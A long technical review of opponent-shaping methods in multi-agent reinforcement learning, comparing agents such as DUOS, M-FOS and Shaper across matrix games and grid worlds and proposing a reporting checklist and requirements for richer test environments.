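A shaper can benefit from a slow learner, so its score at one learning rate may not hold at another. Lee and colleagues first trained DUOS against naive learners with a step size of 3, measured on the average reward per round, and later against step sizes between 1 and 10. The naive learner in the tournament had a step size of 25, yet DUOS earned 3.96 of a possible 5 points per round against it in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS, which had trained against a learner with the tournament's step size, earned 3.88. Shaper, which had trained with learners that used PPO on sampled rounds, earned 3.53. These three scores partly reflect how similar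 the tournament's learner was to the ones each agent had trained with. Running each agent against naive learners with step sizes of 1, 5, 25 and 125 would show how quickly its score falls as the learner becomes less like those in its training.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and copies from separate training runs behaved similarly. But self-play made up 40% of DUOS's early training, and in those trials Lee and colleagues gave both copies the average of their two rewards. This is a legitimate way to estimate the reward from a shared rule in a symmetric game, but it means that training directly rewarded the behaviour that the test measures. The cooperation didn't extend to most other methods. In a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and mutual defection gives 1, DUOS averaged 2.93 with its copies, 1.93 with Shaper and 1.73 with M-FOS.

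M-FOS's results depend in the same way on its training partners, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the version trained against naive learners scored close to the bottom in self-play. In a separate test, the version trained with another M-FOS agent averaged 2.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, but each agent played the partner it had trained with, which is easier than playing a stranger.

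### Shapers against other shapers

Khan and colleagues paired their three shapers, all trained only against naive learners, in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. None updated its parameters during the test, although Shaper and M-FOS could still adapt through memory. The table gives the row player's reward per episode, averaged over five seeds.

| | Against Shaper | Against the Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
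|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| The Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

Shaper earned more with the Good Shepherd than the 22.44 it earned with naive learners. The Good Shepherd also did well, and the pair's joint reward of 48.84 is the highest published for this game. Shaper did far worse with M-FOS, and their joint reward of 12.40 was barely above the 11.12 of two naive learners.

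Two Good Shepherds playing each other earned 0, with a standard deviation of 0. Even mutual defection gives a positive score in this game, since naive learners that mostly defect earn 5.56 each, so a score of 0 means that the two copies never interacted. One possible reason is that the Good Shepherd learned to wait for the learner to approach, which fails when both players wait. Testing it only against naive learners, where it earned 16.16, would not have revealed this failure.

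Khan and colleagues take the table as a sign that Shaper's policies are more robust than the others. Shaper has the highest average, but it isn't the best choice against every co-player. The Good Shepherd earned more against Shaper than Shaper did, and M-FOS earned more against M-FOS than Shaper did. The order of the other two methods depends on whether the average includes self-play. M-FOS averages 7.56 and the Good Shepherd 7.38 with self-play, but the Good Shepherd averages 11.07 and M-FOS 3.22 without it.

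Since no agent's parameters changed, the table measures how well agents play together after training. But in the tournament of Lee and colleagues, the methods that learn online kept learning throughout each trial. Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish their Reciprocator, built to influence other agents while all of them learn, from methods such as LOQA, which aim for a final policy that does well against many others. A test of one kind provides little evidence about a method designed for the other.

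### Exploiters trained against the agent

Testing against a fixed set of co-players may miss a weakness that an opponent could find by looking for it. Lee and colleagues therefore trained exploiters against DUOS and used them both to improve the agent and to test it.

1. They froze DUOS's learned update rule, though not its policy.
2. They trained a small network to maximise its own reward over a whole trial against DUOS. Before each episode, this exploiter saw DUOS's current policy and then chose its own.
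3. They added the exploiter to DUOS's training partners and trained the rule further.
4. They repeated the process six times, with a new exploiter each time.

To measure the result, they trained another exploiter for twice as long and calculated how much more it earned than a reference strategy against the same rule. The reference was tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and random play in matching pennies. In matching pennies, where each round pays +1 or −1, this measure of exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, and fell in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change small enough to be noise.

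The extra training had little effect on DUOS's average score in the prisoner's dilemma, which rose by 0.02 with an interval from −0.15 to +0.19. It mattered more in matching pennies, where DUOS beat three of its six opponents before the training and all six afterwards.

An exploitability score is a lower bound on what an opponent could gain, because it depends on how well the exploiter trained. In the DUOS test, the exploiter could read DUOS's policy, which a real opponent could not do. But it was similar to the exploiters DUOS had trained with, so a different kind of opponent might do better. In the Coin Game, for example, a tree-search planner exploited POLA agents that had withstood a scripted defector.

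### Reproducing the baselines

A new method looks better than it is if the baselines perform worse than they should. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by checking each baseline against the results in its original paper before the tournaments. They wrote down each check and its pass mark in advance.

| Method and game | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | Within 0.1 of the published −0.51 | −0.48 and −0.47 | Entered |
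| M-FOS, Coin Game | About three-quarters of the published scores, in two of three runs | Passed in two runs, with a higher average than published | Entered, flagged as stronger than in its paper |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma | 3.15 per round | 2.97, with one of three runs passing | Entered, flagged |
| Reciprocator, prisoner's dilemma | Shapes the learner in five of eight runs | None with the published formula, all eight with the released code | Entered, using the code |
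| COALA-PG, trained with naive learners only | Return of 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | Entered in the prisoner's dilemma only |
| COALA-PG, trained in a mixed group | Recovery of 0.5 | 0.035 | Not entered |
| LOQA, prisoner's dilemma | The published policy in two of three runs | One of three with the paper's settings, none of three with the released code's | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment, prisoner's dilemma | The published policy | None of six runs | Excluded |

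For several methods, the paper and the code disagree. The Reciprocator's published formula never worked in this test, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the method fails. For Shaper, the paper lists a recurrent layer of 25 units and 5,000 rounds of evolution, while the configuration files give 16 units and 1,000 rounds. Lee and colleagues used the files because 16 units matches the parameter count in the paper. For M-FOS, the paper lists a learning rate ten times lower than the one in the original script. In matching pennies, the lower rate gave 0.134 and the higher rate 0.194, while the published score is 0.20. Anyone using the printed rate would have compared a new method with an M-FOS that scored a third too low.

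The LOQA result is harder to interpret. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with one agent's policy, which resembles tit-for-tat. The agent trained for 4,500 iterations according to the text, but 7,000 according to the figure's caption. The difference could matter because the paper also reports that after some time the games turn into constant cooperation, and the agent then becomes less likely to retaliate. A replication that stops at a different point could therefore find a different policy.

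The sample is also small. If a method works in 60% of training runs, a check that requires success in two of three runs will still reject it 35% of the time. The check also covers only the prisoner's dilemma, while Aghajohari and colleagues rely mainly on the Coin Game. In that game, ten trained LOQA agents averaged 0.3 per step with each other (full cooperators average 0.35) and −0.05 against a constant defector. Lee and colleagues didn't try to reproduce that result.

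Advantage Alignment failed more clearly. If it worked in half of all runs, six failures in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. But the six runs tested a reconstruction. Duque and colleagues released code for other games but not for the prisoner's dilemma, and their paper doesn't give the payoffs for that experiment. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on top of LOQA's code, which had reproduced LOQA's own result at most once. They tried the payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2, and then the same payoffs with 1.5 added to each. Adding a constant doesn't change the differences between payoffs, so both versions had the same scale. If the original payoffs had a different scale, the published settings would produce a different balance between reward and the training bonus for trying varied moves. So the published description isn't enough to reproduce the result, but the original code might be.

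COALA-PG's result also needs careful interpretation. The reconstructed COALA-PG came last in the tournament's prisoner's dilemma, with 1.54 points per round. Lee and colleagues had trained it only with naive learners, because it didn't reproduce Meulemans and colleagues' results in mixed groups. It therefore lacked the training with which COALA-PG agents had learned to cooperate with each other.

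Leaving out baselines that fail their checks is better than beating broken versions of them, but it limits the conclusion. If LOQA and Advantage Alignment are left out, ranking first among the remaining methods doesn't show how a method compares with them.

### What each method may see

The entrants in the matrix games had very different access to their co-players.

| Method | What it learns about the co-player | Other information |
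|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Its moves in the last episode | Own payoffs |
| Shaper and COALA-PG | Its moves in every round of the trial | None |
| M-FOS | Its exact policy, after each episode | Own policy |
| M-FOS with history only | Its moves in the last episode | Own policy |
| LOLA and POLA with opponent modelling | Its moves, from which they estimate its policy | Both players' payoffs, exact returns, and the assumption that it is a naive learner |
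| Reciprocator | Its exact policy, after each episode | Both players' payoffs and practice games |
| Naive learner | Its exact policy, after each episode | Exact returns |

The Reciprocator finished seventh of nine even though it played 2,048 unscored practice games of 20 rounds for each update, or 40,960 practice rounds for every 20 scored rounds. It played them against a fixed copy of the co-player's policy, so the co-player learned nothing from them.

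In the prisoner's dilemma, the version of M-FOS that saw the co-player's policy averaged 1.91, and the version that saw only moves averaged 1.73. In matching pennies, the version that saw only moves did better, averaging 0.04 against 0.01. Extra information doesn't always help an agent, perhaps because agents that train with it come to depend on details of their training partners.

The learner's access to the shaper's policy also matters. A naive learner that knows the exact policy can calculate how the shaper would respond to a move before anyone plays it, while one that sees only sampled rounds must try the move first. Threats and promises should therefore work faster on a learner that knows the policy, and a score against it may overstate how well the shaper would steer one that learns from sampled rounds. For shapers with long memories, such as Shaper, Lee and colleagues gave the learner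 a memory-one approximation of the policy, so the learner was responding to a slightly different policy from the one Shaper played.

An experimenter can also equalise access to information by changing the game. Duque and colleagues did this in a negotiation game where each player normally observes only its own values for the items. Advantage Alignment uses an estimate of the co-player's expected reward, which would have given it an unfair advantage over PPO, so they made both players' values public.

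### Own reward, margin and joint reward

Lee and colleagues score a method by its own average reward per round, weighting all opponents equally and excluding self-play. The margin over the opponent and the pair's joint reward are also common scores. The table gives all three for the prisoner's dilemma, with the margins and joint rewards calculated from the 36 published pairings.

| Entrant | Own reward | Margin | Joint reward |
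|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | +0.33 | 4.03 |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | 1.96 | +0.03 | 3.89 |
| Shaper | 1.94 | +0.34 | 3.55 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | +0.56 | 3.27 |
| POLA with opponent modelling | 1.79 | +0.46 | 3.12 |
| M-FOS with history only | 1.73 | +0.34 | 3.12 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | −0.75 | 4.03 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | −1.39 | 4.67 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | +0.08 | 3.00 |

DUOS has the highest own reward, M-FOS the largest margin, and the naive learner the highest joint reward. The naive learner's joint reward is highest because other players exploit it. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the pair earns 5 points in this version of the game, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so an easily exploited player raises the total of every pair it joins. A high joint reward therefore isn't evidence of mutual cooperation unless each player's reward is also shown.

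DUOS came first despite earning 0.02 to 0.27 points per round less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It beat the naive learner by 3.07 points per round, but would still have come first without the naive learner, averaging 1.93 to 1.83 for LOLA in second place. In Stag Hunt, by contrast, DUOS earned more than its opponent in all six pairings but came fifth of seven. A player earns more than its partner in that game only by hunting the hare while the partner hunts the stag, which gives up the better outcome for both.

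A change to a method can also raise its reward but lower its rank. DUOS played Chicken with a rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. When Lee and colleagues replaced this with a rule trained on Chicken itself, DUOS's score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank fell from first to third of six. The new rule swerves when M-FOS goes straight, so it earned 0.98 per round against M-FOS instead of 0.11. M-FOS gained far more, and its average over all opponents rose from 1.60 to 2.31. Swerving is the sensible reply to an opponent that won't swerve, but it also rewards opponents for going straight, and the rule's exploitability rose from 0.02 to 0.89.

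Own reward is the natural main score, since it is what the agents try to maximise, and the margin is a measure of exploitation.

### Scores that depend on the other entrants

To average over games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues rescale the scores in each game:

n(a) = (s(a) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Here s(a) is the average reward of method a, and the lowest and highest scores are those among the entrants in that game. Lee and colleagues first computed the scores for Chicken without Shaper and added Shaper later, so the published tables show how one extra entrant changes the scores.

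| Entrant in Chicken | Reward without Shaper | Rescaled | Reward with Shaper | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 | 1.000 | 1.52 | 0.829 |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | 1.78 | 0.842 | 1.49 | 0.690 |
| Reciprocator | 1.70 | 0.502 | 1.56 | 1.000 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | 0.196 | 1.53 | 0.868 |
| POLA with opponent modelling | 1.60 | 0.040 | 1.34 | 0.005 |
| M-FOS | 1.60 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 0.000 |
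| Shaper | – | – | 1.35 | 0.032 |

The naive learner's rescaled score is (1.64 − 1.60)/(1.81 − 1.60) = 0.19 without Shaper and (1.53 − 1.34)/(1.56 − 1.34) = 0.86 with it. The published scores, 0.196 and 0.868, differ slightly because of rounding. With Shaper, the naive learner's raw reward fell but its rescaled score more than quadrupled, and DUOS dropped from first to third.

The original entrants played no differently against each other. Shaper almost always goes straight in Chicken, so its co-player can either swerve and get 1 point or crash and get 0. The naive learner earned 0.98 against Shaper and the Reciprocator 0.82, while DUOS earned 0.07 and LOLA 0.06. Even averaged with five other pairings, these differences were enough to change the ranking of the original entrants, whose scores had all been within 0.21 of each other.

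The same stretching affects the average over games. The best and worst entrants are 0.22 points apart in Chicken and 0.64 apart in the prisoner's dilemma, so a gain of 0.1 points adds about 0.45 to the rescaled score in Chicken but about 0.16 in the prisoner's dilemma. A game in which all methods do about equally well can therefore dominate the final ranking.

DUOS still had the highest average over all five games in both cases, at 0.862 without Shaper in Chicken and Stag Hunt (published 95% interval 0.84 to 0.88) and 0.815 with it (0.78 to 0.85). Each average lies outside the other's interval. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs, and here changing the set of opponents affected the average more than that variation did.

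Fixed reference points avoid part of the problem. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven agents share apple bushes that stop regrowing if overharvested. They set a random agent's score to 0 and that of a particular exploiter, trained for a billion steps, to 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and adding another method to the table would not change that number. In the prisoner's dilemma, the natural choice is to set mutual defection to 0 and mutual cooperation to 1, which turns DUOS's 2.18 into 0.59 and the naive learner's 1.64 into 0.32. A tournament average still depends on which methods took part, so any summary should include the full table of pairings.

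### Means, medians and chosen runs

Suppose a learner ends up cooperating in 40 of 100 trials, earning 25 in each, and defecting in the other 60, earning 5 in each. Its mean reward is 13, which it never earned, and its median is 5. Reporting the standard deviation of 9.8 alongside the mean would give readers some warning of the split, but a plot of all 100 results would show it directly.

Khan and colleagues publish both means and medians for the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether the Good Shepherd or its co-player earned more. The co-player's mean reward is 24.35, about 8 points above the Good Shepherd's 16.16. Its median reward is 6.84, about 8 points below the Good Shepherd's 15.24, which would make the Good Shepherd an exploiter.

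A mixture of outcomes can't explain this gap because it is larger than the stated standard deviation of 0.83, as was also the case for Shaper's figures in the Coin Game. Either one of the figures is a misprint or they come from different runs. The learner's mean in the extended trials was 25.43, close to the first mean, so the median is probably the wrong figure. M-FOS has the same problem on a smaller scale, with a mean of 15.49, a median of 10.47 and a standard deviation of 1.28. Shaper's figures for this game agree.

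Selecting runs can also mislead. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of a Melting Pot contest and reported the best of ten training runs in Commons Harvest. If the runs vary roughly like a normal distribution, the best of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In the negotiation game, where training was unstable, they used the point in training where the agent's return was highest. They disclose both choices, and the results show what the method can achieve, but someone who plans to train it once needs the average over all runs.

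### A reporting checklist

1. State the payoffs, with the row player's reward first, and the length of episodes and trials in both training and testing.
2. Describe each naive learner's update rule, learning rate and starting policy, in training and in testing, and report scores for at least three learning rates.
3. Say which agents update their parameters during the test, which adapt only through memory, and which do neither.
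4. Publish the full table of pairings with both players' rewards. Include self-play, and separate copies from the same training run from copies trained separately.
5. Train an exploiter against the frozen agent. Report its gain, how long it trained and what it could see.
6. For each baseline, say whether the implementation comes from released code, the paper or a reconstruction. Give the published result, the pass mark set in advance and the number of runs that passed, and list the baselines that failed.
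7. Tabulate what each method sees of its co-player, and count any unscored practice games.
8. Rank methods by their own reward, and print the co-player's reward beside it.
9. If scores are rescaled, use reference points that don't depend on the entrants, print the raw scores, and repeat the ranking with each entrant left out in turn.
10. Count training runs separately from test trials, plot the result of every run, and label each "±" as a standard deviation or a standard error.
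11. State the rule for choosing runs or stopping points, and apply the same rule to the baselines.
12. Plot the co-player's behaviour by episode, next to the same co-player facing an ordinary learner and next to a trial in which the co-player doesn't learn.

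## What a richer test environment would have to show

If a shaper and a much simpler agent get the same score in a game, careful reporting can't make that game a useful test of shaping. Each fault in the small games points to a requirement for a better environment, and an experimenter can check most of these requirements before a full training run.

| Requirement | Pass test | A game that fails it |
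|---|---|---|
| Memory matters | Train the shaper twice on the same budget, once without memory. The gap in score must exceed the spread between training runs | The Coin Game, where the memoryless Good Shepherd outscored Shaper |
| Selfish learners exploit unconditional cooperators | Train a new selfish learner against a scripted cooperator. It must learn to defect and earn more than mutual cooperation pays | Any game that gives both players the sum of their rewards |
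| A beginner can learn against a competent player | Train one beginner against a frozen expert and another beside a passive partner. Both must reach similar skill, counted in coins or apples | The Coin Game with a fixed viewpoint |
| A change in learning looks different from a loss of options | After the trial, freeze the co-player, restore the world and add a partner that doesn't interfere. The co-player must still behave differently from one that trained with a naive learner | The prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, as far as the published token counts show |
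| Results survive a change of horizon | Rank the methods at several trial lengths, with random endings. The order must hold, or the paper must say where it changes | The Coin Game with 16 episodes |

The memory requirement applies only to claims about shapers that adapt, since a fixed policy can also steer a learner. It is harder to meet than it looks, because memory helps mainly in games where the opponent's best reply to any fixed policy hurts that policy. Matching pennies is such a game, but even Shaper gained very little in the grid version. A designer could mix such a game into another, for instance by making every tenth round of a prisoner's dilemma a round of matching pennies.

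### Checking that the game is a dilemma

Designers can fail to meet the second requirement in the table, even though it sounds trivial. InvestESG is a simulation in which companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, while investors choose which companies to fund. Its designers built it as a social dilemma, but *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) found that selfish agents in the default version did about as well as any others. Even investors who cared almost only about companies' environmental scores didn't change the outcome.

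To find out why, they analysed a simplified version in which investors never move their money. If spending reduces the risk only weakly, it doesn't pay for anyone. If the effect is strong, each company profits enough from its own spending to do it out of self-interest. Spending pays for the group but not for the individual company only when the effect is between these extremes. They then multiplied the effect by 70 in the full simulation, a value they found by trying several.

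Advantage Alignment agents produced the most total wealth in this retuned game, but they reached the same climate risk as companies trained with ordinary PPO while spending less. This is odd for a social dilemma, where selfish companies should spend too little. The gain seems to come from timing the spending and dividing the cost better, which is more a matter of coordinating than of resisting the temptation to underspend.

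The paper's explanation of the success also has little to do with influencing another learner. Early in training, an agent improves faster than it updates its estimate of its expected reward, so its past advantages are positive on average. The term that Advantage Alignment adds to the learning rule therefore works much like a bonus for the other players' gains, and it fades as the estimate catches up. All the companies shared one network and all the investors shared another, so each company learned alongside copies of itself. Demonstrating shaping would require separate learners and a control that keeps the early bonus but removes any dependence on how the game has gone.

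A Schelling diagram checks the incentives more directly by plotting a cooperator's and a defector's rewards against the number of co-players who cooperate. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) drew one for each of nine games in its suite, using policies trained on the total reward as cooperators and policies trained on their own reward as defectors. In Clean Up, Coop Mining and the prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, defecting earned more than cooperating when enough others cooperated. In the other six games, it earned more only when others defected too.

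One of those six is the Coin Game, although Lerer and Peysakhovich's defectors did earn more against a cooperator than a fellow cooperator did. The board and rules differ, but the method may also explain the different results. A policy trained among defectors has learned to race for coins and may be poor at exploiting a cooperator. A diagram of this kind tests only the plotted policies, so it can miss a temptation in the game. The pass test therefore trains a new learner against the cooperator.

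### Several ways to cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can easily agree on what cooperation is. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that this leaves out a common source of failure. Two companies may both prefer a deal to no deal and still disagree about which deal is fair. If each trains its own negotiating agent, the agents may insist on different deals and end up with none. The paper's simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones.

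| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, neither player gains from a mismatch, so there is no temptation to defect, but reasonable designers can disagree about which outcome is best. Bach gives the highest total reward, Stravinsky gives the most to the worse-off player, and a public coin toss between them, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, gives the highest product of the two rewards. Each of these criteria is a welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes that treats the players alike, and each has serious defenders in economics. The other two games leave no such room for disagreement, because a single outcome satisfies all three criteria. That outcome is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the coin toss in a symmetric Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 3 and 2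 or 2 and 3.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of this work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports scores for 40 pairs of LOLA agents trained on the repeated game. Partners that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while agents from different pairs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. Half the first player's reward plus all of the second's is 3 in every matched round and 0 otherwise, so partners matched in about 90% of rounds and strangers in about 45%. Two players who choose at random match in 50% of rounds and earn 1.50 and 0.75, so LOLA agents did slightly worse with strangers than random players would. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same algorithm produced agents that cooperated with strangers.

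The failure is even clearer with amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat, because the designer chooses the welfare function. Agents trained separately to maximize total reward earned 3.87 and 0.97 when paired. Agents trained to avoid inequality earned 2.00 each. When one of each kind was paired, both earned 0, because neither treated the mismatch as defection and so neither changed its behavior.

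Stastny and colleagues found the same pattern in a modified Coin Game where two coins appear together. Both players must step on the "cooperation" coin at once to collect it, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other coin. A designer who cares about total reward wants the players to take every cooperation coin, while one who cares about equality wants the disadvantaged player to take the other coin sometimes. The amTFT agents mistook some of these equalising moves for defection and punished them.

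An obvious remedy is to make agents flexible. In the draft's protocol, each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts, and the pair picks one at random from those both accept. The table shows the rewards in Bach or Stravinsky.

| | Second accepts only equality | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **First accepts only the total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

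Each player does best by insisting while the other is flexible, and both get nothing if both insist. This is a game of Chicken, so flexibility only moves the conflict to an earlier stage. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability.

A score from self-play, or from the prisoner's dilemma alone, can't show that separately built agents will cooperate. A richer test environment should contain at least two cooperative outcomes that different designers could defend, and ordinary methods should lose a clear share of their reward when agents from different training groups meet. LOLA and amTFT agents don't adapt to an unfamiliar agent the way Shaper can, so it remains open whether a shaper could move such an agent from one cooperative outcome to the other.

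### More than two players

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended Shaper and LOLA to groups of three, four and five in four matrix games. A trial had 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds. The games were:

- A prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 point and gives 2 to every other player.
- Snowdrift, in which one player who shovels clears the road for everyone, and those who shovel share the cost.
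- A tragedy of the commons in which everyone gets 5 points if enough players pay 3.
- A Stag Hunt in which each hunter pays 3 points and, if the party is large enough, everyone receives 6 times the share of players who hunted.

A single Shaper agent exploited its naive co-players in every three-player game, with mixed success in larger groups. It struggled most in the tragedy of the commons and the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is rewarded only if a majority cooperates. Total welfare was usually higher with Shaper than with LOLA, but as groups grew, neither did better than naive learners alone.

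In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. It fell when shapers became the majority, because they exploited the few remaining naive learners. In Snowdrift, extra shapers raised welfare by settling which naive learner would shovel. In the other two games, extra shapers didn't help.

The trend with group size is hard to interpret because group size also affects the incentives. The table shows two examples calculated from the published payoffs.

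| Players | Cooperators needed in the tragedy of the commons | Chance that random players reach that number | Gain to the hunter who completes the party in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 0.6 |

Souly and colleagues point out that the tragedy of the commons is easier with five players than with four. The Stag Hunt has a similar irregularity. Its formula lets half of a four-player group succeed, in which case the last hunter to join gives up 3 points and gets back exactly 3. The written description requires more than half, which would make the net gain 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point at every group size but gives the others 4, 6 or 8 points in total, depending on the size.

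A better test would hold the incentive fixed while the group grows, for instance by splitting a gift of 2 points among all the other players. It would also identify whose learning changed, since naive learners respond to each other as well as to the shaper. Freezing one learner at a time would show how much each one's learning contributed. The shapers in these experiments evolved together, so the results for several shapers resemble self-play and provide little evidence about shapers from different designers.

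### Co-players with different learning rules, goals and abilities

Most shapers meet co-players that use the same kind of network, learn from scratch and have payoffs that mirror the shaper's. Deployed agents would differ in all these respects. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, cooperation depended on varied training partners, so an environment with one kind of co-player may remove the pressure to cooperate that it is supposed to test.

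The test has to include kinds of co-player that the shaper did not meet in training. For example, the experimenter could train a shaper against PPO learners at three learning rates, then test it against a learner that uses evolution strategies, a learner that has already mastered the game and a learner with a different reward. The shaper should change each co-player's behaviour more than a naive learner would in its place. The different reward matters most, because a shaper that has only met players whose payoffs mirror its own may have learned what to offer them without learning how to find out what a co-player wants. InvestESG gives companies and investors different actions, and the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky gives players different rewards.

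### Benefits from an unknown giver

In all these games, players can at least partly see who helped them. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) removes that information. The task takes its name from the Manitokan practice of Indigenous nations on the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

1. Two agents move in a grid world. Each sees only the nine cells around it and has its own locked door.
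2. There is one key. An agent that opens its door earns 0.5 points.
3. If both doors open within 150 steps, each agent earns another 1 point.
4. The agent that opens its door first must therefore drop the key for the other.

An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there. Malenfant and Richards tested nine standard algorithms, including several designed for teams, and all earned the shared reward less often than agents that moved at random. Four of the team algorithms almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open made no difference. When the agents also saw their own last action, plain policy-gradient learners did much better than random, though their results varied a lot between runs. The other methods still failed.

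LOLA eventually reached a success rate similar to the best method's, a policy gradient with a correction term that needs no access to the other agent's policy. But LOLA's training was less stable, and its median success over the whole run was lower than that of plain policy gradients. The failures concern credit assignment, or working out which past action led to a reward.

The task is fully cooperative, as the paper says. An agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key, so it loses nothing by leaving it, and nobody can exploit a generous agent. A designer could turn the task into a test of shaping by dropping the shared reward, giving agents 0.25 points for keeping the key and letting them take turns at finding it first. An agent that left the key would then give up 0.25 points and the other agent would gain 0.5, the same ratio as in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A shaper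 would have to influence a learner that can't see which of its rewards were gifts.

### The negotiation game and Commons Harvest

In the negotiation game from Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment experiments, two players divide items that are each worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Both players bid between 0 and 5 for each item, and each receives the item's value to them times their bid, divided by the larger of 5 and the sum of the two bids. A defector bids 5 for everything, while a cooperator bids 5 for items worth 5 to it and 1 for the rest. The table shows the rewards these rules give, averaged over items and divided by 5.

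| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| **Defect** | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.30, 0.30 |

The published figures for play against a defector, 0.25 for a cooperator and 0.30 for a defector, are close to these. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.033 and raises the other player's by 0.167, five times as much, whereas in the standard prisoner's dilemma the other player gains only twice what the cooperator loses. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile even if the co-player reciprocates only weakly, which makes this an easy dilemma. Ordinary PPO agents nevertheless bid high for everything, and PPO agents trained on the total reward cooperated and lost to selfish ones. Advantage Alignment agents began by defecting, moved towards cooperation with each other and weren't exploited by a constant defector. A run took an hour on one graphics processor.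 A designer could make the test harder by bringing the two values closer together. Values of 5 and 2.5 would reduce the ratio of the other player's gain to the cooperator's loss from 5 to 2.

Commons Harvest Open, the Melting Pot game in which seven agents share apple bushes that can die out, is much larger. Each agent sees an image of only part of the world and can zap the others. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby. Training took 24 hours on one graphics processor. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, and no other method averaged more than 0.94.

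What that agent did matters more than its score. Duque and colleagues varied β, the weight on the added term in their training rule.

| β | Typical behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Eats apples as fast as possible | Bushes die out |
| 1 | Guards one bush, eats with some restraint and zaps intruders | Best score in the evaluation |
| 2 | Follows fixed paths and leaves part of each bush | Highest total reward among its own kind, but greedy agents exploit it |

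The agents at β = 2 show that Commons Harvest meets the requirement about unconditional cooperators, but those at β = 1 show why it has difficulty meeting the requirement about options. A zapped intruder can't eat from the bush, whatever it has learned, so the guard would score the same even if nobody's policy changed. The permanent loss of bushes makes this worse, since a learner that meets a bare field late in a trial has no choice to make. The restoration test still works, because the experimenter can freeze the intruder's policy, regrow the bushes, remove the guard and count how many apples the intruder leaves.

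### Held-out partners and faster simulators

Melting Pot has a well-developed method for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes episodes of 1,000 or 2,000 steps in which the tested agents join others with previously trained policies. In Commons Harvest, five copies of the tested agent play with two greedy agents. The partners differ in goals and skill, and testing with them exposes agents that cooperate only with copies of themselves.

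The partners don't learn, however, so these scenarios can't show shaping. A designer could keep the scenarios and let the partners continue learning for several hundred episodes, but until recently this would have taken far too much computing time. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of Melting Pot's Coin Game take about 150 hours with one standard training library and 1,300 with another. Their own version, which runs on a graphics processor, takes 3 hours.

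At these speeds, the 64 billion steps of Shaper's grid-world training would take about 8 days on one processor in SocialJax and 400 days in Melting Pot with the faster library. Episodes of 1,000 steps instead of 128 would make both runs take about eight times as long, so even SocialJax would need two months or several processors. The gain depends on running thousands of games at once, which suits evolution strategies well. A single copy of the Coin Game runs about six times slower in SocialJax than in the original. *JaxMARL* reports a similar pattern, with speed-ups of up to 14 times for one training run and 12,500 times for many runs together.

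SocialJax's published results contain no shaping method. The methods that reached cooperation did so by changing the agents' rewards, an approach that Khan and colleagues criticise for blurring the line between the problem and the solution. In the suite's Clean Up game, agents that pursued only their own reward earned 0 in every run, because nobody cleaned the river and no apples grew. A naive learner there has nothing to learn from, and a shaper would first have to clean the river alone. Agents that shared part of their rewards earned returns of 970 to 1,780, so the game is playable.

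SocialJax also counts cooperative acts in each game, but in Commons Harvest it counts the apples left. Guo and colleagues note that this number stays high even if agents eat nothing, so it has to be read together with the reward.

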